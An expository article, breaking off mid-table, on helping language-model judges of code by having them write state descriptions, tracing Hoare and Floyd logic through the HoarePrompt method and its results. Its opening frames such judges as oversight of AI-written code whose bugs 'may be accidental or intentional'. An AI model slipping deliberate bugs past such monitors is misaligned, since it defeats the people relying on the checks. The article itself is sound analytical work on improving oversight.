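# State descriptions as an aid to AI judges of code correctness

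## Judging code by reading it, and what program verification offers

An AI judge of code is a language model that decides whether a program meets a given requirement. The requirement is usually a few paragraphs of ordinary English, such as a bug report or a programming exercise. A state description is a statement, in words or in logic, of what is true of the program's data whenever a run reaches a given point, for example "after this loop, `best` is the largest number in the list". Computer scientists have used such descriptions to prove programs correct since the middle of the twentieth century. More recently, researchers have begun to ask language models to write them before giving a verdict, hoping that spelling out what each part of a program does will help the models notice errors they would otherwise miss.

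The practical motive is oversight, which means checking a model's output well enough to decide whether to use, reward or reject it. A program's author may now be a person or another model, and models write code faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, makes this argument and adds that bugs in AI-written code may be accidental or intentional.

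### Where code judges work

Code review is the most familiar use. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that OpenAI's review model reads every change the company's engineers propose to its internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to the model's comments were positive. That figure measures whether the comments seemed useful, not how many bugs the model missed.

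Judges also supply rewards in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring behavior more likely, and for code the score normally comes from running tests. *SWE-World* (2026) prompts a model instead of running the tests. The model receives a patch (a set of edits to existing code), a reference patch and the list of tests, and predicts which tests would pass. The reward is 1 if it predicts that all would pass and 0 otherwise. *Dockerless* (2026) uses a judge first to filter the worked solutions that a model imitates and then to provide the reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a judge to choose among several candidate patches for the same bug, and this judge can also provide the reward.

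A human reviewer can overrule an AI judge's bad comment. In training, nobody checks individual verdicts, so a judge that accepts a wrong program trains the model that wrote it to write more programs like it.

### Why a judge reads the program and does not run it

Where a program can be run, running it can be a much better check than reading it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compared the two for security flaws. GPT-5.2 was right 61.16% of the time when it judged source code, and 87.99% of the time when it judged a trace, the record of what happened when a script attacked the program in an isolated environment. Judging a trace is easier because the judge only has to decide whether one observed run broke a security requirement, while a reader of the source has to consider every possible run. However, traces only cover the attacks that the scripts try.

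One reason to judge code by reading it is that running it requires a separate sandbox for each repository, with the right dependencies installed. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give avoiding this set-up as a main attraction of judging patches without running them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) says that execution requires set-up for each task and can give brittle signals, but that judges that do not execute the code can be less reliable and can respond to its style instead of its function.

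Tests may also be missing. A model can write them from the requirement, but it then has to predict the correct output for each input. Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HoarePrompt* on 645 solutions to Codeforces programming contest problems, about half of them correct. Four language models wrote an average of 13 to 28 tests per program, and only 3% to 8% of the programs passed all their tests. The researchers examined the correct programs that failed and traced 58% of the cases to a model that described the logic correctly but computed the wrong expected output. Another 21% came from problems with more than one valid answer. One such problem gives a number x and asks for any smaller y that makes gcd(x, y) + y as large as possible. For x = 10, the test expected 5 and rejected a correct program that printed 9, although both answers reach the maximum of 10.

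Tests that people have written and curated can be wrong in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, each with tests that decide whether a patch fixes it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Because the audit covered only these suspicious cases, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

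Judging code by reading it is still hard. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) selected tasks for which a model could write a correct program, then asked the model to judge other models' programs for the same tasks. GPT-4o, a strong model of that year, wrote 120 correct programs but made only 31 correct judgments. Judging a program evidently takes more than the ability to solve the problem.

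### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

Alan Turing considered how one person could check another's program in a short paper, *Checking a large routine*. He presented it on 24 June 1949 at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) reproduces much of the text.

Turing compared checking a program to checking a sum. The numbers 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104, but confirming that total means redoing the whole addition, since each column depends on what the previous one carried over. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the check splits into small pieces. For example, a checker can confirm that the hundreds column is 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29 without looking at any other column.

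Turing wrote that the programmer should "make assertions about the various states that the machine can reach". His example computed n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. His assertions formed a table with a column for each marked point in the flow diagram, showing what each storage location held at that point. The checker compares the columns for the starting and stopping points with what the programmer claims for the whole routine. He then confirms that each column leads to the next, taking the columns in any order. Finally, he confirms that the routine stops, using a quantity supplied by the programmer that shrinks at every step and cannot keep shrinking forever. The checker does not need to be as clever as the programmer, or to trust him, because a false assertion will fail at some step.

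Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into an exact method. Floyd credited the idea to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn, and Leroy describes the paper as a rediscovery of Turing's. The method attaches a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart and gives, for each kind of command, a condition that the propositions before and after it must satisfy. A counterexample is a set of values for which the proposition before a command is true and the one after it is false. If every command satisfies its condition and the first proposition is true when a run starts, each later proposition will be true when the run reaches it, by induction on the number of commands executed. Floyd also saw that a machine could write many of the propositions. The programmer would tag the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the rest and try to prove the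 result.

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts and introduced the notation that today's developed from. He argued for the method partly by pointing to the weakness of testing, in which a programmer tries a reasonably wide variety of inputs, sees the program work, and comes to believe that it always will.

### The vocabulary on a four-line program

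One example is a program that takes a whole number n, zero or more, and must finish with s equal to the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. In the program, `:=` stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.

```
s := 0;  x := 0
while x < n:
    x := x + 1
    s := s + x
```

A program's *state* is the value of everything it can read or change at a given moment in its run. With n = 5, the state after three passes through the loop is n = 5, x = 3, s = 6.

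A *Hoare triple* consists of a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition. It claims that the postcondition holds after the code if the precondition held before it. For the whole program the triple, in today's notation (Hoare put the braces around the program instead), is

{ n ≥ 0 } program { s = 1 + 2 + … + n }

Hoare added an easily overlooked condition, that the program finishes. Without the third line, x stays at 0 and the program runs forever whenever n is above 0. The triple still holds, because it only concerns runs that end. This is why Turing asked for a separate proof that the program stops. Here that proof could use n − x, which shrinks by one on every pass.

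Many postconditions can be true of the same code. If x = 3 just before the third line, then afterwards "x is positive" is true and so is "x is even". The *strongest postcondition* is the most precise description of the states in which the code can end, given its precondition, and every other true postcondition follows from it. Here it is x = 4. Floyd's rule for computing it, when the precondition is P and the assignment stores an expression e in x, is

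$$\mathrm{sp}(P,\ x := e)\;=\;\exists x_0\,\bigl(x = e[x \leftarrow x_0]\ \wedge\ P[x \leftarrow x_0]\bigr)$$

The rule means that x had some old value x₀, the old description P was true of x₀, and the new value of x is the value of e with x₀ in place of x. For example, if P is x = 3 and e is x + 1, then x₀ = 3 and x = x₀ + 1, so x = 4.

In *HoarePrompt*, Bouras and colleagues give a shorter but incorrect rule for the strongest postcondition of an assignment x := e, which is to replace x with e in the precondition. If x = 3 before x := x + 1, their rule gives x + 1 = 3 afterwards, or x = 2, when x is actually 4. The substitution belongs to Hoare's axiom, which works backwards from the postcondition. For x = 4 to hold after the assignment, x + 1 = 4 must hold before it, so x must be 3. De Bakker showed in *Correctness proofs for assignment statements* that Hoare's axiom yields the weakest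 precondition (the least demanding one that guarantees the result) and Floyd's yields the strongest postcondition.

The University of Washington's *Forward Reasoning with Assignments* lists the mix-up as a common mistake, and one that is easy to miss because the final state can still come out right. For example, suppose x starts at 3 and the program runs `x := x + 1` and then `x := x - 1`. The wrong rule gives x = 2 after the first assignment, when the correct value is 4, but it still gives the correct final value of 3. The mistake does not affect *HoarePrompt*'s experiments, in which a language model writes the descriptions in English and nobody applies the formula.

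Reasoning about a loop also requires a *loop invariant*, because the number of passes isn't known in advance. A loop invariant is a description that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For the program above, one invariant is "s = 1 + … + x, and x ≤ n". It holds at the start, where s and x are both 0 and the sum is empty. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some pass, where x < n must also be true. After `x := x + 1`, Floyd's rule gives s = 1 + … + (x − 1) with x ≤ n, and after `s := s + x` the invariant is true again. When the loop ends, x < n is false and x ≤ n is still true, so x = n and s = 1 + … + n.

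The proof needs the clause x ≤ n. Without it, a checker could establish only that x is at least n when the loop ends, and could not conclude that s is the right sum. In a commentary that Leroy reproduces, F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones observe that Turing's table omits a similar fact, an inequality between the loop's counter and n, which his proof strictly needs.

If the last two lines are swapped, the program adds x before increasing it. After one pass, s = 0 and x = 1, but under the old invariant s should be 1, so that invariant can no longer be used in a proof. The correct description is now s = 1 + … + (x − 1), and for n = 5 the program ends with 10 instead of the required 15. Anyone who wrote down that description accurately would be able to see the bug.

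### Two kinds of error and one score

A judge can accept an incorrect program (*false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (*false rejection*). In code review, a false acceptance lets a bug through, while false rejections waste developers' time and may lead them to ignore the reviewer.

Plain accuracy counts missed bugs and false alarms together. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) introduced a patch judge with 72.2% accuracy, but readers can't tell from that figure whether its mistakes were mostly missed bugs or mostly false alarms. Accuracy also overstates a judge's ability when one class is common. In the easiest version of the test by Zhao and colleagues, always giving the most frequent answer scored 81.18%, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.11%.

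For this reason some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four outcome counts. Write RA for right programs accepted, WR for wrong programs rejected, FA for false acceptances and FR for false rejections. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{RA\times WR-FA\times FR}{\sqrt{(RA+FA)(RA+FR)(WR+FA)(WR+FR)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge no better than chance scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Here are two invented judges, each with 50 right and 50 wrong programs to assess:

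| | RA | FR | FA | WR | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 65% | 0.35 |
| Judge B | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 65% | 0.35 |

For Judge A, the numerator is 45 × 20 − 30 × 5 = 750 and the denominator is the square root of 75 × 50 × 50 × 25, about 2,165, which gives a score of 0.35. Judge B gets the same score, although it misses only 5 bugs and Judge A misses 30. A rise in MCC therefore shows that a judge's verdicts agree more closely with the truth, but not which type of error became rarer.

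Papers that do report the two errors separately differ in which class they call positive. Bouras and colleagues count right programs as positive in their table of results, so the 6.7% true positive rate for model-written tests means that the tests accepted 6.7% of right programs and rejected the other 93.3%. But their appendix describes false negatives as missed bugs. Under that definition, the 93.3% would be the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. MCC is the same under either convention, because switching only exchanges RA with WR and FA with FR. False positive and false negative rates change, so readers have to check how each study defines them.

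### From a proof checker to a language model

Using Floyd and Hoare's logic requires someone to state the requirement in logic and fix the exact meaning of every command. Ugare and Chandra consider this impractical for ordinary repositories, which mix frameworks and languages, and a requirement in English has no formal version to prove the code against. Bouras and colleagues therefore keep the triple of precondition, code and postcondition but write the conditions in English. One of their examples begins with "x is a full name", runs a line of code that keeps the first word of x, and ends with "x is a first name". These conditions are shorter than formal ones and closer to the way people state requirements, but the second is false for a person whose family name comes first.

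A proof checker would reject a false description, because some step of the proof would fail. A language model may write a false description and then rely on it. For the swapped program, a judge could easily write down the expected result after the loop, that s is the sum up to n, and then cite that note as evidence that the program is right. The question is whether writing descriptions still helps a judge tell right programs from wrong ones when nothing forces the descriptions to be true.

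## How a judge describes states through statements and branches

HoarePrompt, which Bouras and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, prompts a language model to describe a program's states one block of code at a time and asks for a verdict only at the end. First, the model reads the requirement and writes a precondition that describes the valid inputs. Given this precondition and the first block of code, it then writes a postcondition for the block. That postcondition becomes the precondition of the next block, and so on through the program. At an `if`, the procedure follows each branch separately and then asks the model to merge the two results. Finally, HoarePrompt inserts some of the descriptions into the program as comments and asks whether the annotated program meets the requirement. Loops need an additional method, which the next section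 covers.

### Describing the valid inputs

The model derives the precondition from the requirement and the first line of the function. If the requirement is to compute the Nth Fibonacci number and the function begins `def func(num)`, the model should write that `num` is a non-negative integer. The prompt includes six worked examples for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting.

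A mistake at this step affects every later description. In one of the six examples, the requirement is for a function that identifies non-prime numbers, and the precondition in the model answer is that `n` is an integer greater than 1. The requirement contains no such limit. A function that treats 1 as prime is wrong, but descriptions that begin with "`n` is greater than 1" will never cover that case. The prompt for programs with several functions includes a prime-checking function with this fault, again under the precondition that `n` is greater than 1.

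When a program has several functions, the model writes a precondition for each and later summarizes what each function accepts and returns. The final prompt contains all the functions and a statement that the program is correct only if they meet the requirement together.

### From one statement to the next

For each block, the prompt tells the model to keep every fact that still holds, update whatever the code changed, and leave out how the code runs. Print and return statements have their own prompts, because a program's correctness often depends on what it outputs. The software that Bouras and colleagues released by default sends several simple statements in one prompt to save tokens.

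Bouras and colleagues also define what an ideal model would do. They treat the model as a probability distribution over English postconditions, given an English precondition and a piece of code C:

$$\mathcal{SP}(\mathit{Post}\mid \mathit{Pre},\,C)$$

The ideal postcondition is an English sentence with the same meaning as the strongest postcondition. To make this exact, write M(D) for the set of program states that a person would take a description D to mean. The loss, which training would try to make small, is then

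$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\mathit{Post}}\mathbb{I}\bigl[M(\mathit{Post})=\mathrm{sp}(M(\mathit{Pre}),\,C)\bigr]\,\log \mathcal{SP}(\mathit{Post}\mid \mathit{Pre},\,C)$$

Here 𝕀 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss falls when the model assigns more probability to exact descriptions. Assigning more to false descriptions, or to true but vague ones such as "`x` is a number", does not reduce it.

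For budget reasons, Bouras and colleagues wrote prompts and worked examples by hand instead of training a model on this loss. They adjusted the prompts and examples after looking over a model's output on a separate pilot dataset. Later work has turned to teaching models to describe states. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, use executable descriptions, which a machine can check. Poroor (2021), in *Natural Hoare Logic*, proposed translating English assertions into logic so that the usual proof rules would apply, which HoarePrompt does not do.

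Even some of the handwritten examples are weaker than the target, the strongest postcondition. In one, `n` is either 3 or 5 and the code is `m = n + 1`. The model answer is that `n` is either 3 or 5 and `m` is either 4 or 6. This is true, but it omits that `m` is one more than `n`. If a later line computes `m - n`, the result is always 1, but the description also allows −1 and 3.

Another example contains a false description. Its code starts with a positive integer `x`, reads an integer `n` from the input and adds it to `x`. According to the example's answer, `x` is now "a positive integer equal to its original value plus `n`". But if `x` was 2 and `n` is −5, `x` is now −3. ("Its original value" corresponds to x₀ in Floyd's rule.) A model can imitate the format of an example without repeating its mistake, so these errors don't show how often the descriptions of real programs are wrong. Bouras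 and colleagues scored the verdicts but did not score the descriptions separately.

### Splitting and merging at an `if`

An `if` statement with one block in each branch takes five prompts. Two of them produce the preconditions of the branches, by adding to the current description that the condition is true or that it is false. Two more produce the postcondition of each branch, and the last merges them. In logic the corresponding rule is

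$$\mathrm{sp}(P,\ \text{if } b \text{ then } S_1 \text{ else } S_2)=\mathrm{sp}(P\wedge b,\ S_1)\ \vee\ \mathrm{sp}(P\wedge\neg b,\ S_2)$$

For example, suppose `x` is an integer and the program replaces it with its absolute value:

```
if x < 0:
    x = -x
```

The first branch begins with "`x` is a negative integer" and ends with "`x` is a positive integer". The other branch has no code, so "`x` is zero or positive" is true at both its start and end. After the branches merge, `x` is zero or positive. A fuller description would add that `x` is the absolute value of its original value.

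The condition must be added before the branch runs. The rule printed in *HoarePrompt* adds it afterwards, which in this example would describe `x` as negative at the end of the first branch. The prompts use the correct order, so this slip, like the one in the paper's assignment rule, does not affect the experiments.

Merging is trivial in logic, where joining two descriptions with "or" keeps both whole. In English, the model has to write one coherent paragraph and can lose cases. This happens in one of the prompt's worked examples, where `y` starts at 0 and changes only if `x` is positive, becoming twice `x` if `x` is above 10 and `x + 5` otherwise. The merged answer covers values of `x` above 10 and values between 0 and 10. It omits `x = 10`, for which `y` should be 15, and the case where `x` is zero or negative and `y` is still 0. If the requirement called for a different result at exactly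 10, a judge reading this description would see no sign of the bug.

An analyzer can avoid this loss by never merging. An engine from a University of Washington course does this, producing one strongest postcondition for each path through the program. However, the number of paths can double with every `if`, so ten in a row can produce 1,024 descriptions, while HoarePrompt always continues with one.

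### State that no variable holds

A program can read or change some state that is not stored in any of its variables. Bouras and colleagues added two kinds of this state by hand and took a shortcut for a third.

Their first addition is the position of an iterator, the object through which Python hands out the elements of a collection one at a time. Because this position isn't an explicit variable, models tended to leave it out of their descriptions. The following program shows why that is a problem:

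```
it = iter([5, 8, 9])
first = next(it)
total = sum(it)
```

The second line takes the 5, so the third line adds only 8 and 9, and `total` is 17. A model that described `it` only as an iterator over 5, 8 and 9 would probably give the total as 22. HoarePrompt therefore keeps an index of the next element, which increases by 1 each time the program takes an element, and includes this index in every description of the iterator. The index is an *auxiliary variable*, a variable added only so that a description can mention something the program's own variables do not record. For common loops over a list or a range of numbers, HoarePrompt uses the position in the list.

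The second addition is the input that the program has not read yet. Programs for contests such as Codeforces usually read their data line by line from a stream called standard input. The precondition lists what the stream contains and in what order, and each description after a read should say what is left. Suppose the input consists of several cases, each with a number on one line and a list on the next. If a program prints "NO" as soon as it sees an unsuitable number and moves on without reading the list, it will read that list as the next case's number. A description that includes the unread list reveals this bug, which the program's variables alone do not show. The method only works when the whole input is fixed in advance, which rules out programs that interact with a user. It also depends on the model keeping the stream in its descriptions. Two of the worked examples contain a line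 that reads input, and neither answer mentions what remains.

The third case is an exception, an error that interrupts a block of code and transfers execution to a handler. The error may come from any line in the block, so some variables may have changed already and others not. HoarePrompt starts each handler with the description that variables may have arbitrary values, rather than tracking which ones changed. This description can't be false, but it discards facts that are still true, such as the value of a variable that the block never changes. The model can recover some of these facts in the merging step, because the prompt for that step includes the original state and the code again. In one worked example, the block divides `a` by `b` and the handler returns `None`. The merged description correctly links the two outcomes to whether `b` is zero.

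### A best value updated too late

Bouras and colleagues use a faulty version of Kadane's algorithm to show how descriptions can expose a bug. The program should find the largest product of any sublist, a run of neighboring numbers in a list. Kadane's algorithm finds the best run in a single pass. Debian's *maximum_subarray.mlw*, a version of the algorithm for sums, gives the key idea as keeping both the best sum found so far and the best sum that ends at the current point.

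Products require a third value, the smallest product that ends at the current point, because multiplying by a negative number can turn the smallest product into the largest. In the list [−2, 3, −4], the smallest product ending at 3 is −6, and multiplying it by −4 gives the correct answer, 24. The solution in the University of Toronto's *maximum product segment* is based on a formal description of all three values.

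In the faulty program, the line that updates the best value has the wrong indentation, so it runs once after the loop instead of on every pass. Here is a program with that fault:

```
def max_product(xs):
    if not xs:
        return float('-inf')
    best_so_far = xs[0]
    largest = smallest = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        options = (x, largest * x, smallest * x)
        largest = max(options)
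        smallest = min(options)
    best_so_far = max(best_so_far, largest)
    return best_so_far
```

For the list [2, 3, −1], the correct answer is 2 × 3 = 6. The values develop as follows:

| After reading | `largest` | `smallest` | `best_so_far` if updated on every pass | `best_so_far` in the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −6 | 6 | 2 |

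After the loop, the faulty program compares 2 with −1 and returns 2. The 6 appeared in `largest` during the first pass, but the second pass overwrote it before the program saved it. If the best value started at minus infinity instead of the first element, the program would return −1, which is also wrong. The bug has no effect on many other lists. For [2, 3, 4], the program correctly returns 24 because the best run ends at the last element.

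HoarePrompt starts with the precondition that `xs` is a list of integers. After the first `if`, it adds the condition that `xs` is not empty, since the program has already returned if the list was empty. An accurate description after the loop would be that `largest` is the largest product of any run ending at the last element, and that `best_so_far` is still the first element. The value of `best_so_far` reveals the fault, because in a correct program it would by then be the largest product of any run in the list. An accurate description of the returned value would also reveal the fault, since the program returns the larger of the first element and the best product ending at the last element, but is required to return the best product of any run.

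Bouras and colleagues count the use of variable names as a strength of working in English, since names help a model summarize code in human terms. But a name only records what the author meant the variable to hold. A model that relied on the name `best_so_far` here would describe the state of a correct program, and that false description would hide the bug.

### How often the descriptions helped

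Bouras and colleagues tested this program with six prompts, each with and without descriptions, and collected ten responses per prompt from each of four models released in 2024. They repeated the test at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The table gives the share of responses in which the model judged the program incorrect at the lowest and highest temperatures. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

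| Model | Without, 0.5 | With, 0.5 | Without, 1.5 | With, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15% | 85% | 11.7% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | 85% | 51.7% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

At the lowest temperature, the three larger models improved by 50 to 70 percentage points. The smallest model still accepted the program almost nine times out of ten, and at the highest temperature it was correct in only 5 of 60 responses with descriptions and 4 of 60 without them. A model evidently has to be able to use a description as well as read it. When Bouras and colleagues later examined HoarePrompt's mistakes on other programs, they found that the judge sometimes ignored a description that contradicted its verdict because the code's structure seemed to match the requirement.

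The experiment shows that descriptions can greatly change a model's verdicts on the same program. It can't show how often this happens across programs, because all 60 responses in each cell concern one program, which the researchers chose to motivate their method. That program is also wrong, so the test can't detect false rejections, and a judge that rejected every program would score 100%. A response counted as a success if it called the program buggy, whether or not it identified the right bug. Results on the full dataset, which also includes correct programs, are better evidence, and a later section covers them.

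Another example concerns a program that should count pairs of numbers whose sum is divisible by x and whose difference is divisible by y. The program added each number's two remainders together and kept only the remainder of that total after division by y. HoarePrompt's description of this line stated the calculation explicitly, and its feedback then identified the error, which was merging two separate conditions into one. For the list [1, 4] with x = 3 and y = 2, the faulty program counts one pair, although the sum, 5, is not divisible by 3 and the difference, 3, is not divisible by 2. The corrected version keeps the two remainders separate.

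In the other example, a model that saw only the code rejected a correct program because it misunderstood the role of an expression that takes the smaller of two costs. A description stating that the variable `c` held the minimum cost at each position led to the right verdict. Descriptions can therefore prevent false rejections as well as false acceptances.

### How many descriptions to show the judge

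HoarePrompt writes a description for every block but shows the judge only those after top-level `if` statements, loops and exception handling, and after lines that return or print something. The final prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning and decide whether the program is correct, based on the requirement and the states given in the comments. It contains no warning that a comment might be false.

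Bouras and colleagues chose this sparse version after pilot tests. Describing the full state at every point raised MCC by 19.7% over a prompt that only asked the model to think step by step, while describing only the key points raised it by 62%. These gains are relative, so if the step-by-step prompt scored 0.15, full descriptions would bring the score to about 0.18 and sparse ones to about 0.24.

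The comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because Bouras and colleagues do not give the underlying scores or say which type of error became rarer. They also give 62% in their abstract as the gain for the full dataset, so the two figures may come from different sets of programs. They hypothesize that too much detail distracts the model from the important changes. Another possible explanation is that showing more descriptions means showing more false ones.

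Formal verification uses denser annotations. Course material at the University of Maryland teaches students to write "decorated programs", which have an assertion on each command, so that the program contains the argument for its own correctness. Sparse comments may be easier for a language model to use, but they leave out the steps needed to check them. A reader who doubts the comment after a loop has to work through the loop again, like the checker in Turing's example who has only the final total of a long sum.

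## How a judge describes loops

A judge can describe a statement or a branch in a fixed number of steps, but a loop may run any number of times. Bouras and colleagues give the rule for the strongest postcondition of a loop with condition b and body S, and the rule refers to itself:

$$\mathrm{sp}(P,\ \text{while } b \text{ do } S)=(P\wedge\neg b)\ \vee\ \mathrm{sp}\bigl(\mathrm{sp}(P\wedge b,\ S),\ \text{while } b \text{ do } S\bigr)$$

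The first part covers runs in which b is already false, so the loop ends at once. The second part covers all other runs, which execute the body once and then start the same loop from a new state. For the earlier program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, applying the rule repeatedly gives "n = 0 and s = 0, or n = 1 and s = 1, or n = 2 and s = 3", and so on. The list never ends unless n has a known limit, so someone has to replace it with one description that covers every case, such as "s = 1 + … + n".

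### Invariants and k-induction

A loop invariant makes that replacement safe. Suppose that P is true when the loop starts and that Q should be true when it ends. An invariant I proves this if it meets three conditions:

1. I is true at the start: P ⇒ I.
2. Every pass preserves I: { I ∧ b } S { I }.
3. I is strong enough at the end: I ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q.

Checking a proposed invariant is often routine, but no algorithm can find one for every program. Proposed invariants tend to fail on a detail. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A variable a starts at 0, and a counter j runs from 1 to m, where m is positive. Each pass either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, and the program must end with a between −m and m.

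ChatGPT-4o proposed that a is always between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j is at least 1, and that m is positive. These statements are true at the start and after every pass, but together they fail the third condition. When the loop ends, j is greater than m, and the statements still allow m = 1, j = 11 and a = 10. They omit the fact that j never exceeds m + 1, a bound like x ≤ n in the proof of the summing program.

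A true description can also fail the second condition, because it records too little about the state. *k-induction* can sometimes prove such a description by looking at several passes together. It has a base case, which checks that a property P holds in the first k states of the loop, and an inductive step, which proves that whenever P holds in k states in a row, it also holds in the next one:

$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}P(s_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall n\ge 0.\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}P(s_{n+i})\Bigr)\rightarrow P(s_{n+k})$$

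*Software Verification Using k-Induction* (Donaldson, Haller and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the method with a loop that starts with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Each pass rotates the values, so that a takes b's value, b takes c's and c takes a's. The claim to prove is that a and b are never equal. Knowing that a and b differ in one state is not enough to show that they differ in the next, since a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 leads to a = b = 2. The program never reaches the first of these states, but the claim alone does not exclude it. If a and b differ in three consecutive states, however, all three values must be different, and the fourth state is the same as the first. The proof therefore works with k = 3, without adding the fact that c differs from a and b.

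With k = 2 the inductive step fails, although the claim is true. Donaldson and colleagues point out that a failed step may mean that the program has a bug or only that k is too small. Leaving out the step would be worse, because checking the first k passes guarantees nothing about the next one. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation as the reason for adding an inductive proof to such checks.

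### Describing a loop from its first passes

HoarePrompt uses a procedure that Bouras and colleagues call few-shot-driven k-induction. The model describes the first k passes one after another, normally with k = 3, and then describes the whole loop with those passes as examples. The faulty version of the summing program, which adds x to s before increasing x, shows how this works:

```
while x < n:
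    s := s + x
    x := x + 1
```

Before each pass, a prompt asks the model to narrow the current description to the cases in which the loop continues. For the first pass, n must be at least 1. The model then describes the effect of the body in the usual way. Accurate descriptions would develop as follows:

| After pass | n | x | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | at least 2 | 2 | 1 |
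| 3 | at least 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row covers every run that gets that far, whatever the value of n, whereas a test would cover only one value. In the final prompt, the model receives the description from before the loop, the loop's code and these three results, and has to describe the state after all the passes. If it extends the pattern correctly, it will write that s is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n − 1, which exposes the bug.

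HoarePrompt's procedure for loops resembles k-induction only in its use of k passes. In k-induction, somebody proposes a property and a solver tests it. HoarePrompt gives the model three example passes, and the model generates a property that seems to fit them. Nothing checks the property against those passes or proves that a further pass would preserve it.

A loop that changes its behavior on the fourth pass can therefore mislead the model. Suppose a program should compute 2ⁿ, and its author has added an operation that keeps only the last digit:

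```
x = 1
for i in range(n):
    x = 2 * x % 10
```

The first three passes give 2, 4 and 8, and the obvious generalization is that x is 2 raised to the number of passes. The fourth pass gives 6, but the correct value is 16. Real k-induction would reject the generalization, because the inductive step fails on the sequence 2, 4, 8, 6. In HoarePrompt, the only safeguard is that the model also sees the code and may notice the `% 10`. Setting k to 4 would expose this bug, but another loop could first give a wrong value on the fifth pass. Bouras and colleagues reviewed HoarePrompt's wrong verdicts by hand and found faulty generalization about loops among the causes, but they do not say how common it was.

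### Smallest difference from what?

Examples can also correct a model's first guess. Bouras and colleagues describe a loop that finds the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. The following code does the same:

```
min_diff = float('inf')
for x in a[1:]:
    min_diff = min(min_diff, abs(x - a[0]))
```

Qwen2.5-72B described the loop in a single step and incorrectly stated that `min_diff` was the smallest difference between neighbors in the list. Adding one unrolled pass to the prompt did not help, but with three passes the model gave the correct description.

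The list [1, 8, 9, 4] shows why one pass may not be enough:

| Pass | New element | Difference from first element | `min_diff` | Smallest difference between neighbors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the first pass, both descriptions give 7, because the second element is next to the first. They differ only from the second pass on, and by the end the correct result is 3 while the mistaken description gives 1. An example can rule out a wrong description only if the wrong and correct descriptions give different results for it.

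The mistake could cause either type of wrong verdict. The description would make the program look right if the requirement asked for the smallest difference between neighbors, and wrong if it asked for the smallest difference from the first element.

### What unrolling was measured to do

To choose k, Bouras and colleagues tried four values with Llama 3.1 70B on 140 programs kept separate from the main dataset. With k = 0, the model describes each loop in one step.

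| Passes described (k) | MCC | Tokens, relative to k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 25 |

The score was highest at k = 3 and fell at k = 5, which cost more than twice as much. This is only weak evidence that three passes are better than one or five, because with 140 programs, chance can easily move an MCC of this size by about 0.08 in either direction, more than the gap between the best and worst settings. Every setting was tested on the same programs, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests.

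The token count also rises faster than k. Nested loops are a likely reason, because HoarePrompt unrolls the inner loop again in each unrolled pass of the outer one. With three passes of each loop, it has to describe the inner body nine times.

The main dataset of 645 programs gives better evidence. Unrolling three passes of each loop raised MCC there by 25.7% on average over describing the loop in one step, and used 10.9 times as many tokens. (Bouras and colleagues give 28% in their abstract, which is close to the average of the four models' separate gains.) The next table gives the results by model. Each cell shows the result for one-step descriptions, then the result for three passes. False rejections are a share of the correct programs, and false acceptances are a share of the incorrect ones.

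| Model | MCC | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.119 → 0.159 | 33.4% → 30.0% | 55.0% → 54.6% |
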